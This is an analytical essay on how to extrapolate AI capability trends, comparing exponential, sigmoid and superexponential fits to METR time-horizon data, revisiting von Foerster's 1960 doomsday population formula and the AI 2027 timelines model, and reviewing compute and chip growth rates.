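Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for their sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential. The horizons are in minutes, so these figures correspond to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. This comparison favours the sigmoid because they fitted it to minimise exactly this error, whereas METR fitted its line to minimise squared errors in the logarithms.

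The choice of error measure changes which models most affect the fit. Suppose a curve overestimates a five-hour model's horizon by 20%. The error is one hour, and its square is 1. If the curve gives a four-minute model a horizon of forty minutes, the error is 0.6 hours and its square is 0.36, so the tenfold error counts for less than the 20% one. If the horizons are first converted to base-2 logarithms, the squared errors are 0.07 for the five-hour model and 11 for the four-minute model.

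When a curve is fitted in minutes to the data that Ge and colleagues used, missing GPT-5's 138-minute horizon by 5% adds more to the total error than assigning GPT-4 almost twice its 5.4 minutes. Yet METR's confidence interval for GPT-5 ran from 68 to 281 minutes. A fit in minutes therefore gives the most weight to the models with the largest absolute uncertainty. Fitting logarithms is better, since the uncertainty in a horizon is roughly proportional to its size. But GPT-2 then counts as much as GPT-5, and a recent slowdown would show up in only a few of the points.

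Ge and colleagues make another argument that doesn't depend on the single sigmoid. They propose that a model's horizon is the capability of the base model multiplied by a boost from training it to reason at length before answering.

horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set the size of each contribution, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. When each component follows its own sigmoid, the fit puts the inflection point at 21 November 2024 for the base component and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. Ge and colleagues conclude that the gains from scaling up base models had run out and that reasoning kept the overall curve rising. Their projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then flattens.

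This model has an in-sample error of 204, and a version with two exponentials in place of the sigmoids has an error of 2,875. Ge and colleagues count this as support for the sigmoids, but the comparison is doubtful. If we shrink the reasoning term to zero, the two-exponential version becomes a single exponential like METR's, which has an error of 340. If Ge and colleagues had fitted both to minimise the same error, the more flexible version could not have done worse. Its higher error must come largely from the fitting method, since they fitted the two-component models to success rates on tasks instead of to the horizons.

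They also prove a theorem about what happens when several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points multiply together. The main idea follows from the fact that a product's growth rate is the sum of its factors' growth rates. Three factors that each grow at rate 1 give a total rate of 3. As they level off one by one, the total drops to 2, then to 1, and finally to almost nothing. If the product doubled every four months at first, it would then double every six months and later every twelve.

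Ge and colleagues describe the middle period as continued exponential growth, though they note that its base shrinks. Exponential growth has a constant base, so this is a slowdown, and on a logarithmic axis the curve bends downward throughout the period. The theorem therefore doesn't explain how a series of S-curves could produce the long straight line in METR's data. A line like that requires new components to start contributing as old ones fade, as reasoning did in 2024. Ge and colleagues accept this, saying that their model plateaus by construction unless another breakthrough arrives, and that the data are not enough to tell whether one will.

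They also acknowledge that their models have more parameters than METR's, that they had too few data points to test any of the models on fresh data, and that nobody has validated the assumption that the components multiply. They call continued exponential growth plausible and say they want to offer an alternative, not a definitive rebuttal. The version for the machine-learning conference ICML has a bolder title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but still aims only to show how fragile exponential forecasts are.

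Other work supports their point about fragility. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis on LessWrong, fits four curve shapes to METR's newer data, including a plain exponential and a curve with a ceiling, and finds that all four fit about equally well. The exponential reaches a time horizon of one month in September 2028 on average, while the curve with a ceiling almost never reaches one month.

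### What happened to the plateau

Later measurements soon exceeded the single sigmoid's ceiling. In January 2026, shortly before the Ge paper, METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Part of the increase comes from METR's change of tasks in the meantime, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the fitted ceiling by the same proportion brings it to about six hours at most, half the central estimate for Opus 4.6.

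In May, METR warned that its tasks could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still found rapid improvement in the abilities that matter for AI research, though those abilities were becoming harder to measure.

The two-component model predicted a plateau only from the second half of 2026, so the measurements from early that year don't test that prediction. The rapid improvement that Kinniment and colleagues found in November counts against an early plateau.

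METR's original trend also looks too low. If we start from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes in November 2025 and add 55% for the change of tasks, doubling every 196 days gives about six hours in February 2026, when METR measured Opus 4.6, and 12 hours only in late August. But six hours is just inside the 95% interval for Opus 4.6, so this one measurement can't rule out the old trend.

### How long an unexplained trend lasts

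Scott Alexander's May 2026 essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* focuses on predicted plateaus that did not happen when expected. He agrees that every exponential must end, but says that "this doesn't necessarily happen at the exact moment you're doing your analysis". In one of his examples, the World Energy Outlook forecast year after year that new solar installations would level off, but they kept growing. The United Nations made a similar mistake with falling birth rates, repeatedly predicting that the decline was about to slow.

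Alexander also gives an example of a trend that did level off. The airspeed record rose through three or four generations of technology, including propellers and turbojets, each of which took over when its predecessor reached its limits. The record stopped rising at about 3,500 km/h, when nobody had enough reason to pay for another generation. Ge and colleagues describe AI in much the same way. Alexander argues that an engineer and an economist might have foreseen the end of the trend because they understood what was driving it.

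For trends that nobody understands, he recommends Lindy's Law, by which a process will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. The reasoning is that we probably aren't seeing the process at a special moment. If we arrive at a random point in its life, the share of that life already over is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. After t years, the chance that the process ends within another s years is then

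s / (t + s)

This chance is one half when s equals t, so the median remaining life equals the current age. Alexander dates the AI trend from 2019, which makes it seven years old. The trend's chance of ending within two years is 2/9, or about 22%.

The obvious objection is that the starting date decides the answer. Each date in the table is defensible.

| Start of the trend | Age in May 2026 | Chance of ending within two years | Median end |
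|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, early growth in training compute | 16 years | 11% | 2042 |
| 2019, GPT-2 | 7 years | 22% | 2033 |
| January 2024, faster growth in time horizons | 2.3 years | 46% | September 2028 |
| September 2024, first reasoning model | 1.7 years | 55% | January 2028 |

Alexander's wording suggests starting the count late, because he counts from the last time the trend changed shape. If time horizons began to double faster in 2024, the chance of another change within two years is nearly one half. That figure covers a change in either direction, so the next change could be another acceleration rather than a plateau.

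Deciding what counts as one trend causes similar trouble. A forecaster could have correctly predicted a plateau in the speed of propeller aircraft, even though the overall airspeed record kept rising for decades. METR's first set of tasks reached the limit of what it could measure in 2026, but the models kept improving.

We also probably aren't looking at the trend at a random moment. Alexander compares the forecaster to someone who happens to walk past a geyser and reads when it last erupted. But people argue about the METR chart because its latest points are startling, and a trend can be startling just before it levels off as well as halfway through a long rise. Sandberg and colleagues warn that a related rule, proposed by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, may help date an inflection point if we know when the process began, but doesn't apply in the same way to the ceiling. An S-curve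 spends most of its time near the bottom or the top, so we are least likely to find ourselves halfway up.

The hindcasts are a firmer basis than Lindy's Law for expecting a trend to continue, because Farmer and Lafond could check thousands of forecasts against what happened. Lindy's Law is a fallback for someone with no comparable record and no knowledge of the causes. Alexander uses it to argue that the burden of proof is on those who say AI progress will stop soon. But the same formula also weakens the case for long extrapolations, because it gives a trend that began in 2019 only a 41% chance of lasting another ten years.

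## When doubling times shrink

An exponential trend can break by speeding up as well as by levelling off. Growth is superexponential when the doubling time keeps shrinking, for example from twelve months to ten to eight, and the curve then bends upward even on a logarithmic axis. Some forecasts of AI progress assume this kind of growth. Some formulas for it reach infinity on a date we can calculate, while others stay finite forever even though their doubling times also shrink towards zero.

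### Fitting infinitely many doublings into a finite time

Suppose the first doubling takes a time T₁, and every later doubling takes a fixed fraction r of the time of the one before. The first n doublings together take

T₁ · (1 + r + r² + … + r^(n−1)) = T₁ · (1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

If r is less than 1, r^n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the total never exceeds T₁ / (1 − r). Infinitely many doublings fit into that time. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, r is 0.9 and the limit is ten times the first doubling time. If each takes 5% less, the limit is twenty times, and if each takes 1% less, it is a hundred times.

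Now suppose the nth doubling takes T₁/n, for example a year, then six months, then four, then three. The total time, in units of T₁, is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which grows without limit because the third and fourth terms together exceed 1/2, as do the next four terms, the next eight, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would therefore take infinitely long, so the quantity is finite on every date. Felten's condition for reaching infinity, a doubling time that shrinks towards zero, is not sufficient, because the doubling time must also shrink fast enough.

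The table gives the total time needed for a number of doublings, in multiples of the first doubling time.

| Doublings | Constant doubling time | Each 10% shorter | nth takes T₁/n | Each half as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4.1 | 2.3 | 1.94 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.5 | 2.9 | 1.998 |
| 50 | 50 | 9.9 | 4.5 | just under 2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | just under 10 | 7.5 | just under 2 |
| Limit | none | 10 | none | 2 |

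The T₁/n series never reaches infinity, yet it completes ten doublings in less than half the time the 10% series takes. The 10% series catches up only after more than 12,000 doublings, when both quantities have grown by a factor with more than 3,700 digits. We can therefore infer very little about how fast a formula grows over any practical range from whether it reaches infinity.

Natural selection can produce a gentler case. Halley (2026), in *Hyper-exponential growth in an epidemic model*, describes a population whose members reproduce at different rates. The faster ones make up a growing share, so the average growth rate rises steadily, and the population follows

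N(t) = N₀ · e^(gt + σ²t²/2)

Here g is the initial growth rate and σ² is the genetic variance in fitness. The doubling time keeps shrinking, but the curve never reaches infinity at any finite date.

### Growth that speeds up with size

In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises with the size of the quantity:

dx/dt = a · x^(1+ε)

Dividing by x shows that the growth rate is a · x^ε. If ε is zero, this is an ordinary exponential. If ε is positive, we can divide both sides by x^(1+ε) and integrate, which gives

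x^(−ε) = x₀^(−ε) − ε · a · t

The right-hand side falls in a straight line, and x becomes infinite when it reaches zero. This happens at

t* = 1 / (ε · a · x₀^ε)

and the solution is

x(t) = x₀ / (1 − t/t*)^(1/ε)

Each doubling multiplies the time left until t* by 2^(−ε), so the doubling times shrink by a constant fraction, as in the series with r = 2^(−ε). If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, ε is about 0.15. The curve reaches infinity at a finite date for any positive ε, though a tiny ε puts that date far away.

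The simplest case is ε = 1, where x is proportional to 1/(t* − t). Halving the time left doubles x, so each doubling takes half the time left. If 64 years remain, the next doubling takes 32 years and the one after that takes 16. After six doublings, one year remains, and the seventh takes six months.

Doubling times can shrink when new things come from combining pairs of old ones, because x things form about x² pairs. *Super-Exponential Growth in Models of a Binary String World* (Villani and Serra, 2023) studies strings made of the letters A and B, where new types of string arise when one string splits or two join. If every combination produced a new type, the number of types would become infinite in a finite time. In simulations that counted only types that had never appeared before, growth still looked more like this than like an exponential. But when Villani and Serra counted individual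 strings instead of types, and let each reaction use up its ingredients, growth levelled off. So combining pairs leads to runaway growth only if the ingredients remain available for reuse.

### An infinite population by 13 November 2026

The most famous hyperbolic forecast is *Doomsday*, published in *Science* in November 1960. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot asked what would happen if the human population kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

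They began with the usual assumption that crowding slows growth, because animals compete for food and predators find them more easily. This leads to a logistic curve, which fits fruit flies in milk bottles reasonably well. Humans, they argued, may differ because they can communicate. They form coalitions, until the whole population resembles a single player in a game against nature. A larger population may then protect its members better and raise their living standards, so the growth rate would rise with the number of people. Von Foerster and colleagues made it proportional to N^(1/k), where N is the population. This is the hyperbolic equation with ε = 1/k, and its solution is

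N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s, leaving out any that seemed to be copied from one another. A least-squares fit gave k = 0.990 ± 0.009 and K = 179 billion, with a typical deviation of 7%. Because k is so close to 1, each doubling takes almost exactly half the time left. The fitted date of infinity, t₀, was 2026.87 ± 5.5 years, or between spring 2021 and spring 2032.

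The title of von Foerster's paper nevertheless named an exact day, Friday, 13 November 2026. A date given to a hundredth of a year covers about four days, and one of these was von Foerster's birthday. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who calls the exact day a joke and points to the error range.

Von Foerster and colleagues also tested how stable the date was. They calculated that, with the evidence available in their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. When extended backwards, the formula put the first human about 200 billion years ago, although astronomers at the time estimated that the universe was 24 billion years old. Von Foerster and colleagues explained that the assumption about communication loses its meaning that far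 back, so they knew the formula held only over a limited range.

The next table compares their formula with United Nations population estimates.

| Year | Formula | Actual population | Yearly growth rate in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion | 3.7% |
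| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion | 5.9% |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.9 billion | 14% |
| Start of 2026 | 205 billion | 8.3 billion | 114% |

For three decades the real population was slightly ahead of the formula. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists his 1987 article "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula began to lose accuracy only around 1993, halfway to doomsday.

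But the growth rate had left the hyperbolic path long before. It peaked in the 1960s, as Shendruk (2026) notes in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*. *Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth* dates the change of pattern to about 1966, when there were just over 3 billion people. At its peak, the actual growth rate was about 2% a year, well above the formula's rate at the time, so the population stayed ahead of the forecast until the 1990s. Anyone who compared only the totals in 1987 would have thought the forecast was holding up, two decades after growth had begun to slow. Comparing the growth rates would have revealed the problem much earlier.

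According to Halley, the acceleration ended because growing prosperity and education led people to have fewer children, not because of hunger or disease. The formula left this cause out. Rising living standards were supposed to speed up growth, but past a certain point they slowed it down.

Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". This is true of the formula but a little unfair to the paper, which ends by calling for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population steady by cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 value, or slightly more than two children per family. Von Foerster and colleagues expected this to be extraordinarily difficult, and the proposals they mentioned included laws and heavy taxes on large families. The global birth rate is now roughly half that of 1960, according to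 Shendruk. In most countries it fell without such laws or taxes.

The article caused a sensation in newspapers and magazines around the world, as MacEachern (2026) recounts in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*. When the predicted date arrived, the population was about 8.3 billion, according to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026), and much of the comment was about the forecast's purpose. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026) draws on conversations with von Foerster and describes the paper as tongue-in-cheek. Rocha says it was meant to show that extrapolation is hopeless in a system that can regulate itself, and to urge people to limit population growth before the planet's finite resources did.

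The paper's subtitle supports this reading, since it makes the infinite population conditional on growth continuing as before. But the paper was only partly a joke. Von Foerster and colleagues concluded "with considerable confidence" that technology would keep pace with the population for at least three more generations, so people would be "squeezed to death" before they starved. They took the fit seriously as a description of the past and as a warning about what would happen if nobody acted.

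### The superexponential option in AI 2027

In April 2025 a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), part of the supporting research, estimated when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply.

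The simpler of their two methods extends METR's time horizons, using the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. It starts from 15 minutes in March 2025, with a central estimate of 4.5 months for the first doubling. Each later doubling takes either the same time as the last, 10% less or 10% more. Lifland gave shrinking doubling times a probability of 45%, and Jurkovic gave them 40%. Their two main reasons were that METR's recent data showed faster doubling than the longer trend, though on few data points, and that the step from one-month to two-month tasks seemed smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks.

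The model also added a separate speed-up for AI that helps with AI research, so even its "exponential" option accelerated. Without that addition, the superexponential option gives a horizon in minutes of

h(t) = 15 / (1 − t/45)^6.58

where t is in months. It reaches infinity after 45 months, around the end of 2028.

The pseudonymous writer titotal, a computational physicist, derived this kind of equation in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025). He pointed out that the date when the curve reaches infinity depends only on the first doubling time and the rate at which doubling times shrink. Even if a model could handle only nanosecond tasks and a superhuman coder needed a horizon of a trillion years, the curve would reach that horizon before the end of 2029. A Reddit user had run the forecasters' own simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds. The most likely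 arrival date for a superhuman coder was still in the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

We can see the effect by calculating how long the horizon would take to reach ten years of human working time, which is Lifland's central estimate of the horizon a superhuman coder would have.

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Constant 4.5-month doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
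| 15 minutes | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1 second | 26.1 | 117 months | 42 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 52.1 | 234 months | 45 months |

Starting 60 billion times lower delays the forecast by more than 13 years if doubling times are constant, but by only eight months if they shrink. The target level also matters little when doubling times shrink. Jurkovic thought a horizon of six weeks would be enough, one eightieth of Lifland's ten years. The curve reaches those two targets 28 months apart with constant doubling times and less than eight months apart with shrinking ones. A dispute about what a superhuman coder must be able to do therefore barely changes the shrinking forecast, because it assumes growth that passes every level within a few years.

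In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published in December 2025, the forecasters agree with the algebra but object to changing the starting horizon without changing the doubling time. They argue that how easy the next doubling is depends on what the AI can already do. A model with a much shorter horizon should therefore also have a longer doubling time, which shifts the whole curve to the right.

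In the hyperbolic equation, the growth rate is a · x^ε. titotal lowers x but keeps today's growth rate, which requires a larger a. The forecasters would instead keep a and let the growth rate fall. Starting from 15 nanoseconds, the first doubling would then take about 16 years, and x would reach infinity after about 163 years. Keeping a fixed answers the nanosecond example well and is the more natural reading of a model in which growth depends on size.

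It doesn't show whether 10% is the right rate of shrinkage, though, and the forecast depends heavily on that number. With the same first doubling time, the curve reaches infinity in 90 months at 5% shrinkage and in 30 months at 15%. titotal noticed that, according to the caption of a graph published with the scenario, each doubling gets 15% easier, while the model used 10%. Lifland agreed that the graph did not represent the model.

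The forecasters concede that they spent little time comparing functions and chose a simple one. For the reply, Lifland estimated the difficulty of various steps before checking what his estimates implied for the curve. Comparing steps measured in hours with steps measured in weeks implied that doubling times shrink by about 7% per doubling, while comparing weeks with years implied about 30%. These intuitive estimates suggest that the original curve accelerates too much at short horizons relative to long ones. He kept the same function, with a median shrinkage of 8%, because he had no better one that was similarly simple.

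titotal fitted two superexponential curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points. In one, each doubling took 8.4% less time than the last, while the other never reached infinity. Both fitted about equally well, but by 2030 the first gave an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months. The forecasters accept that many curves fit the past data, and they don't regard the recent speed-up as strong evidence. They rest their case on conceptual arguments.

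One of the forecasters' reasons for expecting each doubling to be easier than the last is that skills such as planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes matter more as tasks get longer, and carry over from one long task to another. titotal suspects that doublings will instead get harder for today's models, because they learn from huge numbers of examples and there are far fewer examples of long tasks than of short ones. Both arguments are plausible, but neither establishes how likely superexponential growth is. The forecasters now think it deserved a higher probability than the 45% Lifland gave it, even though correcting the model's errors and weaknesses moved its median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029.

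### The latest date at which a formula can fail

The population can't become infinite, so at least one assumption behind the 1960 formula had to fail before the date when the formula reaches infinity. Biology sets a slightly earlier deadline. Even if half of all people, whatever their age, had a baby every nine months and nobody died, the population would take about 15 months to double. The formula's growth becomes faster than that in 2024, at about 71 billion people. Actual growth departed from the formula almost sixty years earlier, at just over 3 billion. The deadline was correct, but it couldn't be used to predict when growth would change course or at what population.

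Forecasters who tried to predict the level at which growth would stop did not do much better. *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem* describes how the biologist Raymond Pearl and others fitted logistic curves to the human population and predicted a series of ceilings, all of which the population passed. In 2021, *Footprints to singularity* combined accelerating growth with limited resources to predict a peak followed by a collapse. It gave an 80% chance that the population would peak between 2018 and 2023, at 7.2 to 7.6 billion. By late 2026 the population was about 700 million above the top of that range.

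The date when a growth formula reaches infinity can be misleading, even in a model where we know every limit. Halley simulates an epidemic in which each successful mutation makes the virus more infectious. Each strain grows exponentially, but ever faster strains keep taking over. With his parameters, the formula for the total number of infected people reaches infinity after about 144 days, but it assumes an endless supply of new strains. With only the first hundred strains, the same equations give about 320,000 infected people on day 144, out of a population of 7 billion. In the simulation, the virus starts to run out of people to infect only around day 160.

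Villani and Serra note that mathematical modellers often use equations that run to infinity, because they expect some assumption to fail before then and plan to switch to a different model when it does. The curve in *AI 2027* can be defended in the same way, since Lifland and Jurkovic used it only up to the time horizon they thought a superhuman coder would need. They also argue that an infinite time horizon is possible because of how METR defines the unit. If so, their curve, unlike the population formula, could reach infinity without breaking any physical law.

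A forecast depends on whether the doubling times will keep shrinking until the quantity reaches the level in question. A long record of acceleration is useful evidence that they will, but not a guarantee. Halley thinks the world's population may have grown exponentially until about 1500, but its growth clearly accelerated for more than four centuries after that. That acceleration stopped within ten years of the *Science* article.

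## Whether doubling times in AI have shrunk

Some doubling times in AI have shrunk and others have lengthened. Since 2023, models' results on software and mathematics tasks have improved faster than before, while the computing power of AI chips sold has grown more slowly. The size of each change depends on the starting date and, for measures of ability, on the choice of tasks.

### Training compute

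OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018), the source of the best-known early estimate, estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is more than elevenfold growth a year. Compute rose more than 300,000-fold in about five years, from AlexNet, which recognised objects in photographs, to AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go.

Later estimates drew on more models and gave longer doubling times. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla et al., 2022) estimated that training compute had doubled about every six months since 2010, compared with about every 20 months before that. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. This is equivalent to doubling every 5.2 months, with an interval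 of 4.6 to 6 months. Growth in training compute therefore sped up once, around 2010, but since 2020 it has been slower than the rate OpenAI estimated.

Part of the difference comes from AlphaGo Zero, the last model in OpenAI's series, which took about 1.6 × 10^23 operations to train in 2017. GPT-3, the largest language model OpenAI released in 2020, took only about twice as many. Because AlphaGo Zero was such an outlier, growth looks too fast in a series that ends with it and too slow in one that begins with it. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. Training compute doubled every eight months on average between AlphaGo Zero and Grok 4, but about every six months between GPT-3 and Grok 4.

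From either starting point, training compute has grown more slowly than the old trend of doubling every 3.4 months. It grew about 3,000-fold between AlphaGo Zero and Grok 4, whereas at the old rate it would have grown about 170-million-fold.

### Chips, data centres and capacity to run agents

The slowdown is clearest in chip sales. According to Epoch AI, the computing power sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so the doubling time rose from 4.6 months to about nine. Nvidia's new H100 chip led the 2023 surge, which followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its next generation, Rubin, in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

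An earlier estimate from Epoch AI put growth at 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a doubling time of seven months. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, says this figure also comes from a trend fitted to quarterly sales. The two estimates differ largely because the earlier one includes the surge, while the other covers only the period after it. One year of sixfold growth followed by two years of 2.5-fold growth averages 3.3-fold a year. Most of the slowdown came around the end of 2023, not between the two publication dates, as the headlines alone might suggest.

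Growth in a single quarter is weak evidence about the trend. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the Google chips shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. The number of chips rose by only about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from a switch to more powerful chips. A supplier that switches to a new chip generation can have a three-month doubling time for one quarter without changing the industry's pace by much.

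Growth in the largest single sites may have sped up. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It had earlier estimated that the computing power of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months. However, a data centre and a supercomputer are not quite the same thing. The record also moves in a few large jumps, from the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips in September 2024 to 200,000 in February 2025 and 300,000 that June. The largest site can also grow faster than chip sales if companies put a bigger share of their chips in one place.

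Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while the chips' total computing power grew 2.6-fold. Much of the gap comes from newer chips, which run agents more efficiently. Epoch AI expects growth in capacity to slow. There is no matching estimate for earlier years, so we can't tell whether capacity is doubling faster than before.

| Quantity | Earlier doubling time | Recent doubling time |
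|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest runs | 3.4 months (2012 to 2018) | 5.2 months (since 2020) |
| Computing power of chips sold per quarter | 4.6 months (2023) | 9 months (since 2024) |
| Computing power of the largest site | 9 months (supercomputers) | 7 months (data centres, since August 2024) |
| Capacity to run agents | no estimate | 5.5 months (year to mid-2026) |

Use of AI can grow much faster than capacity for a while. Epoch AI estimates that the value of the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers use has recently doubled about every month. At that pace, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, which no supply of chips could match. A doubling time that short reflects how quickly people in one company took up a new tool.

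### METR's estimates by starting date

METR introduced time horizons in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It estimated that they had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and noted that the trend might have accelerated since 2024. METR also reported that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, so the full record showed no sign of growth that would reach infinity at a finite date.

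By August 2025 the case for an acceleration was stronger. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that the doubling time had fallen from about 210 days historically to about 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. He had thought a larger speed-up was possible. Some arguments had implied a horizon of eight hours by then, but the new GPT-5 had a horizon of just over two.

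In January 2026, METR published *Time Horizon 1.1*, which used a revised set of tasks. The next table gives METR's doubling times on both sets, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets where METR provides them.

| Models in the fit | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

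On both sets of tasks, the estimated doubling time is shorter when the window starts later. The three windows overlap, so their estimates aren't independent, but if the doubling time had been constant, they should differ only by noise. The longest window averages the recent pace with several slow years. The shortest describes recent models better but includes few of them, and starting a window where the curve seems to steepen tends to exaggerate the change.

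A one-off jump can also make a short window misleading. Suppose horizons double every seven months, and one new technique also quadruples them overnight. In a two-year window that includes the jump, ordinary growth contributes 3.4 doublings and the jump adds two, so the average doubling time is 4.4 months. Once the window no longer includes the jump, the estimate returns to seven months.

For the old tasks, ryan_greenblatt's doubling times for 2024 and 2025 are both longer than the 109 days METR found for the two years together. A jump of this kind could help explain the difference, because a single line through both years includes any jump between them, while separate lines for each year can miss it. METR's estimate also included later models, such as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025.

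### How the choice of tasks changes the answer

For *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which brought the total to 228. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the length of the rest. With the new set, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. That is 21% shorter, which makes the growth rate 26% higher, though METR describes the change as 20% faster progress.

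Most of that change comes from lower scores for old models. On the old tasks, horizons rose from 5.4 minutes for the first GPT-4, in March 2023, to 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which is 5.7 doublings. On the new tasks, they rose from 3.5 minutes to 320, or 6.5 doublings. About four fifths of the extra growth comes from GPT-4's lower score and the rest from Opus 4.5's higher one. The models were the same, so the revision shows that the earlier estimate was uncertain, not that AI development sped up in January 2026.

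The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days partly because METR kept the old scores for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of rerunning them. The new scores are lower in the middle of the series and higher at the end, so the points curve upward slightly more, but the slope of the fitted line is the same. METR notes that the straight line now fits slightly less well.

METR also changed the software it uses to run the tests. With the tasks unchanged, the new software lowered GPT-4o's horizon from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 minutes to 164. METR attributes only a small share of the overall revision to the software, and much of the rest to changes to the tasks and random variation between runs.

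Growth may also look faster in some periods than in others because the difficulty of the tasks rises unevenly with their length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) uses results from 26 models on METR's tasks to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with the time a human needs. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty hardly rises. A model therefore needs much less improvement to raise its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both steps have the same height on METR's logarithmic axis.

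Leading models crossed this easy stretch at about the time the trend seemed to accelerate. On the new tasks, GPT-4o had a horizon of about 5 minutes in May 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about 60 minutes in February 2025, so the horizon doubled about every 80 days. It then doubled about every 113 days until November 2025, when Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes. The confidence intervals are wide enough that the two rates could be equal. Still, these figures are a reason to be wary of the 89-day estimate, which covers the whole period when models were crossing the easy stretch. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

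### The 3.6-month estimate

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. They needed harder tasks to measure this, because in March METR had only about 230 tasks covering everything from one second to more than 20 hours, and none took longer than 30 hours. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). On the new tasks with checkable answers, the best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours.

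We can't tell from these figures alone whether progress slowed, as the rise from January's 89 days to 110 suggests, or accelerated further, as the drop from 131 days suggests. January's revision cut the since-2024 estimate by 20 days, from 109 to 89, with many of the same models. The gap between 89 and 110 days is about the same size, so a change of tasks could account for all of it. The November estimate also covers models that did not exist in January. To find out whether the pace changed between the two reports, METR would have to run the same models on both sets of tasks and fit lines from the same starting dates.

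The current time horizon is firmer evidence that growth has outpaced the original trend. In March 2025, the longest horizon was about one hour. Doubling every 196 days would have brought it to just under nine hours by November 2026, a third of the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues found. Growth from one hour to 27 over those 20 months implies an average doubling time of 4.2 months. This calculation mixes old and new tasks, so it can't establish whether the true doubling time is 3.6 months or 4.2, but the original trend could have held only if the new tasks overstate horizons threefold.

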